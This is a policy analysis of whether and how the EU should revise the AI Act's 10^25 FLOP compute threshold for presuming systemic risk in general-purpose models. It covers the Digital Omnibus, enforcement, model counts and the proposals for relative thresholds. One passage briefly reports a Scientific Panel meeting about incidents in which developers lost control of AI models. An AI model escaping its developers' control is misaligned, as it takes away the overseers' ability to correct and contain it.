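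This may be a larger change than France had requested. A thorough revision of the criteria might go beyond what a delegated act can do and require the Parliament and the Council to legislate. They got an opportunity to do so in November 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### Priorities for 2026

During the Omnibus negotiations, the Commission ranked the secondary measures it still had to adopt under the Act in an internal document, which Bertuzzi (2026) described on 11 February in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. The priorities included procedural rules for general-purpose models, regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings in which companies can test AI systems) and the AI Office's role in market surveillance. The Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models and to a method for estimating energy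 consumption.

Two days later, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of the MLex report, listed a "compute-threshold review" among the priorities in its headline. It put the rules on enforcement procedure, including safeguards and fines, at the top of the list and said the Commission might still adopt the lower-priority measures in 2026.

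The designation criteria in Annex XIII are separate from the threshold. The Commission can still use the existing criteria to designate a model, but their lower priority means that in early 2026 officials were more interested in revisiting the threshold than in refining the method for designating models below it.

How much weight this deserves is uncertain, because the evidence is a second-hand account of an unpublished document and a review can end without any change. On 9 April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. He saw the issue as an early test of whether the Act could adapt to the market without making the law unpredictable.

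The conflict affects how developers plan. Suppose a company intended in April 2026 to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the existing threshold, it had to prepare for the duties on systemic-risk models. If the Commission then raised the threshold to 10^26, some of that work would have been unnecessary. But a company that skipped the work because it expected an increase would be in breach if the increase never came. Even without a delegated act, a clear statement that the threshold would stay the same for a year would have helped both kinds of company.

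### Why Article 51 is unchanged after the Omnibus

The Omnibus mainly responded to delays in implementing other parts of the Act. Standards for high-risk systems were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those systems. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes its changes as "targeted amendments" to address certain implementation challenges.

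During the negotiations, Germany referred the other governments back to its broader proposals, set out in its October paper and in further comments of 16 January. It did so in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects the views of 21 governments from February 2026. It is not clear whether Germany, another government or the Parliament turned the idea into a formal amendment to Article 51.

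Other governments mostly wanted to finish quickly. Denmark argued that extending deadlines should remain the main objective. Finland opposed additions that would complicate the talks and push adoption closer to August 2026, when important parts of the Act would start to apply. Even Belgium, which supported a Spanish proposal to ban another type of AI system, did not want that proposal to delay the rest.

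Time pressure only partly explains why the legislators left the threshold unchanged. They did find time to add a ban, which had strong support, on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. They had less reason to spend time on the threshold because the Commission could already change it alone. Governments that wanted a higher threshold could reasonably expect a delegated act to raise it later.

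The Council settled its negotiating position on the Omnibus, which became Regulation 2026/1744, on 13 March 2026. The Parliament adopted its position on the final text on 16 June, the Council followed on 29 June, and the regulation is dated 8 July. The European Commission's consolidated version of the Act labels every passage that the Omnibus added or amended, and Article 51 has no such label. The regulation therefore left both the 10^25 figure and the Commission's power to change it unchanged.

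The Omnibus may still have made a quick revision less likely, because it gave the Commission new tasks with fixed deadlines, while a revision of the threshold has no deadline and is easy to postpone. In a statement for the minutes, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission said it was "deeply concerned" about the deadlines for two of the new tasks.

### The Scientific Panel

On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed the 60 independent experts of the Scientific Panel. The panel's alerts can lead the Commission to designate a model. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) also lists model classification and evaluation methods among the panel's subjects. Members serve two-year terms in a personal capacity, and most work in universities. The Commission says their combined expertise includes measuring compute. Bengio, who supported a revision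 in 2025, is a member of the panel.

The panel has no vote on a delegated act, and Article 51(3) does not require the Commission to wait for its advice, but its opinion could still matter a great deal in court. If the panel recommended a particular figure, the Commission would have a technical justification that would be hard to challenge, because opponents would have to show a manifest error. If the panel concluded that 10^25 no longer reflected the state of the art, a government suing the Commission for failing to act would have much better evidence that a change was necessary.

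So far the panel has dealt with more urgent matters. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of AI models, and afterwards contributed questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. At its second regular meeting, on 23 November, members discussed evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not list the threshold among the topics, but the AI Office invited members to suggest subjects for future work, so any of them could propose it. The discussions on evaluations could also contribute indirectly to a revision, because the Commission would need reliable tests before it could supplement the threshold with benchmarks.

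### Enforcement at 10^25 and the position in December 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, or 15% of turnover. Any provider of a general-purpose model can be fined, but a provider above the threshold has more duties that it could breach. The smaller European developers that France and Germany wanted to relieve therefore have more to lose from being above the threshold.

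The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expected companies to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office has therefore begun to enforce the law with the 2023 threshold, and a later increase would not erase breaches committed in the meantime unless the new act provided for it.

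The AI Board's agenda for 17 September also covered enforcement priorities, recent incidents and cooperation between market surveillance authorities, according to Brinsa (2026), *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*. The Board met again on 18 November. On 16 November, the AI Office briefed the Advisory Forum, which represents companies, civil society and academia, on new AI capabilities and the automation of AI research. Members then discussed AI companions and AI agents, on which the AI Office wanted advice, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

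The Commission could still be reviewing the threshold internally, since it can prepare a draft for months before showing it to anyone. But by early December 2026 there was no sign of a public call for evidence on the threshold or a panel opinion about it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated on 21 October 2026, lists seven milestones running to August 2028, none of which is a revision of the threshold. Even if the Commission adopted a delegated act before the end of December, a new figure would be unlikely to take effect before spring 2027 because of the three-month objection period.

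## The case for raising the threshold to 10^26

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that a threshold meant to track a fixed level of ability would have to be lowered repeatedly, and each reduction would bring in more old models. They think a threshold works better for identifying the models at the frontier at any given time, and suggest aiming for the 10 to 20 most advanced.

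By that standard, 10^25 is too low. They write that it "would capture too many models", including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. One reason is that a model that was dangerous when new may become less so once people have built defences, sometimes with the help of other AI models. The regulator's capacity is also limited, and staff who spend time on an outdated model have less for a new one.

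Supporters of raising the threshold accept that a higher one would miss some capable models, and they rely on the Commission to designate those models individually. When smaller models gain abilities that once required a very large training run, they want regulators to use other tools first and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

The rest of the study is more cautious than the recommendation. It accepts that 10^25 may be reasonable if the aim is to cover a broader range of models, and says that the link between capability and systemic risk is poorly understood. The claim that older models are probably safe is therefore an expert judgment, and no tests of those models support it. The study proposes evaluating the models above the threshold and treating the threshold as too low if the evaluations keep finding minimal risk. The AI Office has had the power to evaluate models since August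 2026, so it could now start collecting that evidence.

### How many models exceed each threshold

The study forecast the total number of models above 10^25 FLOP for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across the three dates, its confidence intervals run from 25 to 2,007 models. The top of that range is about 80 times the bottom, so the AI Office can't use the forecast to decide how many people to hire. The forecast supports little more than the expectation that the number of models would keep growing.

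Actual counts are nearer the bottom of that range. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI development, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. It listed another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but could not rule out. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimated that roughly two new models a month crossed the threshold during 2024. If that pace had continued, the total would now be about 70. The true figure could easily be higher, because observers told Bertuzzi to expect a wave of new models in 2026.

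More recent reports of Epoch AI's count are inconsistent. The website Tech Jack Solutions put it at 12 models in April 2026 and at more than 30 less than two weeks later. Neither looks like a full count for 2026, because the first is far below the number of models Epoch AI had listed a year earlier and the second matches that older number.

Even a careful count is uncertain near the threshold. Where developers do not disclose their training compute, Epoch AI sometimes infers it from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but the method put it above, at 1.5 × 10^25. The AI Office has better information because providers have to give it their own figures.

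Far fewer known models exceed 10^26 FLOP than 10^25. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's list, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 do, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. A September 2026 summary by Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer models may well have used more compute, but their developers have not published the figures.

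Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates past trends to project about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the existing 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would thus substantially reduce the number of models covered, though Epoch AI's middle projection is still higher than the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues had in mind.

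### What the AI Office can handle

The capacity argument depends on the small size of the AI Office's enforcement staff. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the Parliament that the Office has more than 140 staff, of whom more than 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a slightly lower figure for the unit in July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 people across the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, and reported that the Commission expects about 40 more posts across the two during 2027.

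Critics think the AI Office has too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the office significantly under-resourced and cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had asked for at least 200 in the compliance and safety units, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The same article compares the office's €46.5 million budget with the £100 million the UK's AI Safety Institute had when it began. At least two of the office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025.

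If about 70 models are now above 10^25 FLOP, a safety unit of 40 people has a little over half a person per model. If raising the threshold to 10^26 cut the number of models to 15, the unit would have between two and three people for each, which might be enough to read a provider's risk assessment closely and repeat some of its tests.

This calculation overstates the problem, because the Act gives most of the work to providers. The Commission may run its own evaluations but does not have to evaluate every model. It could examine the 15 models that worry it most and still hold the providers of the other 55 to their duties. It would have to process more notifications, incident reports and requests for release, and it would catch fewer breaches among the models it rarely examined. Limited staff is a better reason to set priorities than to exempt providers from testing their models.

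### Industry and European developers

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, made the same request as Erben and colleagues some months before their study came out. It asked the Commission to speed up a delegated act raising the threshold to 10^26, ideally before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. It argued that 10^25 covers models less capable than those the legislators meant to include. The submission supports using training compute for now, chiefly because it gives companies legal certainty, but favours moving to direct tests of capability as these improve.

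It also objected to a rule the Commission was considering in its draft guidelines, which would add the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train the base model. If a developer trained a model with 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, and a smaller company fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^23, the total would be 1.01 × 10^25. The smaller company would then become the provider of a systemic-risk model after adding about 3% to the compute. The submission warned that companies might avoid even minor safety improvements to stay below the threshold. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would limit this problem to modifications of much larger models, but would not eliminate it.

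For European developers, part of the case is that a training run at 10^25 FLOP keeps getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If chips accounted for the whole cost, a run that cost $50 million in mid-2025 would cost about $22 million two years later. The existing threshold therefore covers smaller companies every year, even if their models are no more advanced relative to the leading models.

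Mistral AI, a French start-up, is the usual example of a company that a higher threshold would help. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Mistral Large 2 used 2.1 × 10^25. They are the only models from an EU developer on its list, and both would fall below a threshold of 10^26. Large American companies would also no longer have duties for their older models, but they would save less. They need evaluation teams and strong security for their newest models anyway, and can extend these to older models at little extra cost. A company whose largest model is at 2 × 10^25 has to build all of this for that model alone. This helps to explain why France wanted a review.

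Raising the threshold may help start-ups only temporarily. A start-up that wants to compete with the leading developers will eventually train a model above 10^26 FLOP, and would then have the same duties with less experience of meeting them.

### The 10^26 thresholds in US law

Supporters of an increase can also point to the United States, where 10^26 has become the usual figure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the order showed that a compute-based reporting rule is workable, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if developers tried to evade it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In Epoch AI's data, the first model with estimated training compute above 10^26 is Grok-3,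 released the following month.

Two US state laws have since adopted the 10^26 figure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10^26. If the EU also adopted this threshold, a developer could use roughly the same cut-off in the EU and both states, though it would still have to check which operations each law counts.

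Both state laws combine a compute threshold with a revenue test. They reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a start-up that trains a very large model faces lighter ones. The EU Act has no revenue test, so its compute threshold has to separate advanced models from ordinary ones and, in effect, large companies from small ones. This is a reason to set the threshold higher than a law with both tests would need to.

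The US and EU thresholds also serve different purposes. In 2023 the US government chose 10^26, which no known model had reached, so that it would hear about the next generation. The EU's threshold of 10^25 already covered GPT-4. The duties differ too. The California law mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, while the EU Act requires them to evaluate models and reduce risks. A shared threshold of 10^26 would simplify compliance, but the American choice is weak evidence that systemic risk begins there.

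### Which models would leave the class

The table applies both thresholds to a selection of well-known models, using Epoch AI's estimates. All of them exceed 10^25.

| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | With a threshold of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | 2.1 × 10^25 | No longer presumed |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | No longer presumed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | No longer presumed |
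| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.8 × 10^25 | No longer presumed |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 5.0 × 10^25 (speculative) | Probably no longer presumed |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Probably no longer presumed |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Uncertain |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Still presumed |
| Grok 4 | xAI | about 5 × 10^26 | Still presumed |

Claude Opus 4 could fall on either side of a 10^26 threshold, because Epoch AI estimates that its training compute was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI gives no estimate for several other important models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would exceed the threshold.

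Providers of models that left the class would still have the basic duties for general-purpose AI models, but no longer those in Article 55. Open-source developers would gain a little more, because they could again claim the exemption from some of the basic duties. Meta might not be able to, because according to the industry submission, the Act's definition of open source excludes restrictive licences such as that of Llama 4.

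The Act does not specify what happens to a model whose provider has already notified the Commission. Its reassessment procedure is for models that the Commission has designated, and its rebuttal procedure is for models that still meet the condition. The most natural reading is that the presumption ends when the new threshold takes effect. The model would then stay in the systemic-risk class only if the Commission could show that it has high-impact capabilities. Since the Commission must keep its list of systemic-risk models current, it would have to remove those that no longer qualify. A careful delegated act would settle this by setting a date on which the old duties end.

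The timing of the change could make a large difference for older models. Article 111 of the Act gives providers of general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply, and this covers nearly every model on Epoch AI's list. If the Commission sent out a draft in early January 2027 and neither the Parliament nor the Council extended the objection period, a new threshold could apply by late July, just before providers of those models had to meet the Article 55 duties. If there were an extension or a delay of a few weeks, they would have to comply in August and could stop in the autumn.

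The Commission could still designate any model that fell below the new threshold, including older ones. Under Annex XIII, a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market, which would count in favour of designating a popular older model such as GPT-4o. Raising the threshold also would not affect models the Commission had already designated.

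### Capable models between the two thresholds

Opponents of an increase worry that the AI Office would lose track of capable models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. They can cite Grok 4, which had more pretraining data than any other model at the time but was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If one of those smaller models used less than 10^26 FLOP, the higher threshold would not have covered a model about as capable as the largest one known.

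This is a serious problem because a threshold that includes Grok-3 but leaves out a better model released later would not serve the purpose Erben and colleagues set for it.

Supporters of raising the threshold answer that the Commission can still designate a more capable model that falls below it. But the Commission first has to know that the model exists and what it can do. Below the threshold, a provider has no duty to notify the Commission before or during training. The AI Office could still request the technical documentation, which must include training compute, but developers of open-source models are exempt from keeping it. The office would often have to rely on public benchmarks or an alert from the Scientific Panel, so it would usually learn about a model after its release. If the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, a few months without required safeguards could matter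 more than the eventual designation.

How much this counts against an increase depends on how many such models there are. If only one or two a year match the leading models using less than 10^26 FLOP, the AI Office can monitor them individually. Most of the companies able to build them are well known, and several have other models above 10^26, so the office is already in regular contact with them. If there are a dozen a year, designation would become the main way models enter the class, and the staff freed by raising the threshold would spend their time on contested decisions.

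### How long 10^26 would last

A single increase would also soon be out of date. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset only 17 months of growth. The threshold has not changed for three years, long enough for training compute to grow 125-fold at that rate.

The largest runs that Epoch AI has been able to estimate grew somewhat more slowly. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, released 28 months earlier, or roughly fourfold growth a year. The original threshold was about half of GPT-4's training compute, but 10^26 would be a fifth of Grok 4's. To restore the original proportion, the Commission would have to set the threshold at about 2.4 × 10^26, even if no larger model had appeared since.

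Supporters can use this comparison to show that 10^26 is a modest request, since it would cover models further behind the leader than the original threshold did. A threshold of 10^26 would also already be outdated when it took effect. Epoch AI's projections for 2030 put 235 models above 10^26 in the median scenario and 61 in the conservative one. Even the lower number is three times the maximum Erben and colleagues wanted in the class.

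A threshold of 10^26 would also fall behind the largest models, but 10^25 is ten times lower, so this is not a reason to keep it. Still, the Commission could not treat an increase as a lasting solution. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year and discuss ways of linking it to the largest models. A delegated act takes slightly longer than six months even without delays, so the Commission would often begin one review before the threshold set by the previous one had taken effect.

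## The case for tying the threshold to the largest models

Any fixed threshold becomes easier to reach as hardware improves. According to Lee (2025), *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, the world's largest data centre in December 2025 could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. Since GPT-4 used about twice 10^25 FLOP, that site could train over 450 models a month at the existing threshold.

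Some proposals would therefore give the Commission a method for setting the threshold so that it keeps pace with the largest models. Erben and colleagues describe most of these methods in the same study that recommends 10^26. As Ansari points out, the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically. No court has decided whether a delegated act could add one.

### The proposed methods

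The simplest formula sets the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could instead follow the growth trend across all the leading models. One unusually large model would then have much less influence on the threshold.

Regulators could also start from the number of models they want to supervise. If they chose 15, the threshold would be the training compute of the fifteenth-largest model. Erben and colleagues would choose the number by studying how many developers are at the frontier. This method would give the AI Office a predictable workload, but the threshold would not depend on how dangerous any model is. Regulators would also need a rule for counting variants, or one company could fill half the places with updates of a single model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek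 made R1 by training V3 further.

The remaining proposals leave the decision to people. Under regular reviews, officials would reconsider the threshold once or twice a year after consulting companies and technical experts. Under continuous assessment, a permanent expert body would follow developments and recommend a change whenever it saw a need.

Erben and colleagues recommend reviews twice a year in their study's executive summary, but in the fourth chapter they lean towards continuous assessment, because permanent staff would build up expertise and notice trends that an occasional committee might miss. The two approaches are compatible, since the summary also recommends that the AI Office monitor developments between reviews and call an early one if necessary. The Commission would still have to adopt a delegated act, so continuous assessment could speed up the advice but not the legal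 procedure.

### Where the formulas would put the threshold today

The estimate by Epoch AI that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year has a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, its doubling time in months is:

12 × ln 2 / ln g

That gives 6 months for fourfold growth and 5.2 months for fivefold growth.

If the legislators had tied the original 10^25 threshold to this trend at the end of 2023, fourfold annual growth would have multiplied it by 4^3, or 64, by the end of 2026, and fivefold growth by 5^3, or 125. The table compares the results with a threshold at a tenth of the largest run.

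| Formula | Threshold at the end of 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 10^25 in 2023, growing fourfold a year | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| 10^25 in 2023, growing fivefold a year | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| One-tenth of Grok 4 | 5 × 10^25 |
| One-tenth of GPT-6 Astra | about 9 × 10^25 |

The Grok 4 row uses Epoch AI's estimate. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from the New York Times, which estimated that training the model took nearly 10^27 calculations, about 50 million times as many as OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018 (cited in Parekh's 2026 newsletter post, *AI*).

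Both versions of the trend formula give a threshold above Grok 4's training compute. The fivefold version also gives one above GPT-6 Astra's, so the presumption would cover no model with a public compute estimate. The original threshold was about half of GPT-4's training compute, which left little room for error if the largest runs later grew more slowly than the trend. They seem to have done so, since the record for training compute less than doubled between Grok 4's release in July 2025 and October 2026, if the newspaper's figure is right.

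There are good reasons to expect slower growth. A researcher told Transformer that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require a tenfold increase in computing capacity each year, which he considered unrealistic. Companies also need their chips for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's AI capacity grew at that rate while the largest training run grew fivefold a year, the run's share of that capacity would double every year, rising from 10%, for example, to 80% in three years. About a third of the growth since 2018 has also come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

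A threshold at a tenth of the largest run avoids this problem, because it rises only when somebody trains a larger model. But it depends heavily on a single figure. Replacing Grok 4 with GPT-6 Astra as the largest run raises the threshold from 5 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which would remove GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, from the class.

### How many models a relative threshold would cover

The main attraction of a relative threshold is that it should keep the number of models it covers fairly steady. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning tested this in their April 2025 forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They began with the total computation available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This was a weighted average that gave a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold growth three times the weight of the 6.3-fold growth in past training data. They assumed that developers would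 use 40% of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years.

They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023, most of the compute went to the largest models. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of Google's Gemini Ultra accounted for 90% of the total. Kumar and Manning assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest model would use between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. They drew models at random from each size range until they had used up that range's share of the compute, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

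The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three rows count all models released up to that date, and the last row counts only those released in that year.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
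| One-tenth of the largest run (new models) | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above each fixed threshold rises by more each year, while the number above the relative threshold stays at about 15 new models a year. Regulators could adjust that number by setting the threshold closer to or further from the largest training run. A threshold at about a third of that run's compute (half an order of magnitude below it) would cover 6 to 8 new models a year, and one at about a thirtieth (one and a half orders of magnitude below it) would cover 20 to 24.

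Older models would leave the class as the threshold rose above them. If the largest training run grew four to five times each year, a model that matched the record on its release would fall below a tenth of the new record after 17 to 20 months, and smaller models would leave sooner. With 15 new models a year, the class would hold at most about 25 at once. It would hold about a dozen if the new models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between the threshold and the largest run. That is close to the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues want regulators to focus on.

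The forecast has some weaknesses. Kumar and Manning checked their method against data from 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% intervals, but they had used the same data to build the method. Some median estimates were far off. In 2021, 19 models came within a factor of ten of the largest run, compared with a median estimate of 9. Epoch AI's data omit less notable models, which makes the medians too low. The forecast also includes models that developers may never offer in the EU.

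Epoch AI separately projects slow growth in the number of models trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The historical median since 2010 is only 3 a year, and its main projection reaches 11 in 2030, with a range from 3 if only one or two companies can still afford the largest runs to 56 if many can. A relative threshold would therefore protect the AI Office from the growth of compute, but only the method that fixes the number of models would protect it from an increase in the number of companies at the frontier.

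### What developers would need to plan

Erben and colleagues warn that a moving threshold could make planning difficult, because a training run typically takes two to six months and a company may not know which threshold will apply when the run ends. If the threshold changed every six months, every six-month run and a third of two-month runs would overlap with a change. If it changed once a year, half of six-month runs and a sixth of two-month runs would.

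The damage would usually be limited, because a rising threshold can only release models from the class. A developer that plans a run below the current threshold will still be below it when the run ends. A developer just above it may pay for an evaluation team and then find that the duties no longer apply, which is wasteful but not a breach of the law. The serious risk is that the threshold falls, which could happen under a formula if the AI Office found that it had overestimated the largest run. The Commission could prevent this by providing that the formula can never lower the threshold, so that any reduction would need a separate decision.

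Erben and colleagues propose that regulators publish a non-binding expected range for future thresholds, based on the growth trend, to help developers plan. If the threshold were 10^26 today, fourfold to fivefold annual growth would imply 4 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 in a year and 1.6 × 10^27 to 2.5 × 10^27 in two years. Since the largest runs have recently grown more slowly than the trend, regulators would have to update the range often, and a company that relied on an old one could badly misjudge the threshold.

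The study also suggests a mandatory minimum period between changes, with an emergency procedure for unexpected breakthroughs. A one-year minimum would fit EU procedure fairly well, but no urgency procedure is available for emergency changes, so the Commission would have to rely on designation.

Any review would have to allow for future growth in training compute. Erben and colleagues calculate that regulators who review the threshold every six months should allow for a doubling in that time. The EU needs a larger margin because a delegated act takes at least six and a half months to take effect. Suppose that the largest run used 10^27 FLOP on the day the Commission finished its draft, that compute grew fourfold a year and that each threshold applied for a year. If the Commission chose a tenth of that run, 10^26, the threshold would be about a twentieth of the largest run when it took effect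 and an eighty-fifth when it expired. If it instead chose 4.2 × 10^26, a tenth of the largest run expected halfway through the threshold's year, the threshold would start at a fifth of the largest run and end at a twentieth. That error is tolerable, and the threshold would be known in advance.

### Secret figures and strategic disclosure

A relative threshold requires a reliable figure for the compute used in the largest training run, and most developers keep such figures secret. Notifications to the AI Office would not fully solve this, because the Act covers only models that providers place on the EU market. A model that a company uses internally, or sells only in China, could be the largest in the world without appearing in the Office's records.

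Outside estimates of training compute can be far off. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimated the compute behind the company's Claude models. Most of those released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and some considerably less, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one commenter who had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for its Opus 4 models now thinks that several of them were probably below 10^26. If regulators misjudged the largest run by a factor of three, a threshold tied to it would be wrong by the same factor.

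The AI Office could try to fill the gaps as Epoch AI does, by inferring training compute from benchmark scores. But this method overestimates the compute used by efficient developers, because it assumes that a strong model must have used a lot of it. An efficient model could then raise the threshold even though its developer never used the estimated amount of compute.

Companies could also time their disclosures to move the threshold. Erben and colleagues see this as a weakness of reviews and continuous assessment as well as of formulas. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest known run, which is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If a company announces a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold rises from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and all the company's models between those two values leave the class. The company loses very little by announcing the run, since its new model would have been in the class anyway.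 A company could also keep a large run secret to hold the threshold down, so that smaller rivals remain subject to the class's duties.

Regulators could make this harder by counting only models on the EU market whose compute they have checked, and by basing the threshold on several models instead of one. If the formula used the geometric mean of the five largest runs, quadrupling one of the five figures would raise the threshold by about a third. Under a formula based on the single largest run, the same change could quadruple it. Fixing the number of models has a similar advantage, because one new model at the top moves the others down only one place. But both methods need accurate figures for more models.

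Developers have recently become a little more open. In November 2026, OpenAI published the trend in its models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training, and Anthropic responded with its own in December. Both did so as part of a discussion about voluntary limits on AI progress. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that AI companies rarely share this kind of data. They might also share compute figures if a threshold depended on them, though they would then have more reason to share them selectively.

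### Leading models that are not among the largest

McCandlish's statement also supports a more basic objection to all methods that rank models by compute. According to IT之家, he said that the Claude models below 10^26 FLOP included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The trend formula's threshold of 6.4 × 10^26 or more would have excluded all of these models. A threshold set at a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's compute would have excluded nearly all of them, and one set at a tenth of Grok 4's would have covered only those above 5 × 10^25.

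This matters because the presumption is meant to catch the most advanced models, which need not be the largest. If one developer trains less efficiently than another, a formula tied to the first developer's compute could exempt the second developer's better model from the presumption. The statement covers "most" Claude models and does not reveal how much compute the company's very largest ones used. It is still strong evidence against an automatic formula, because it comes from a developer with access to the real figures.

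In 2025 Erben and colleagues thought training compute was still growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, though they said the uncertainty was high. They acknowledged that a threshold based on the largest runs might not capture gains in efficiency. Designating capable models that fall below the threshold could make up for that only while such models remained rare.

Reviews handle this problem better than formulas because reviewers can look at more than compute. Erben and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider the number of models covered, the capabilities of recent models and the evidence on efficiency. They also ask whether regulators could pay for ablation studies, in which researchers remove improvements from a training method one at a time to measure how much compute each saves. These experiments are extremely expensive at frontier scale, so most of the evidence would still have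 to come from developers.

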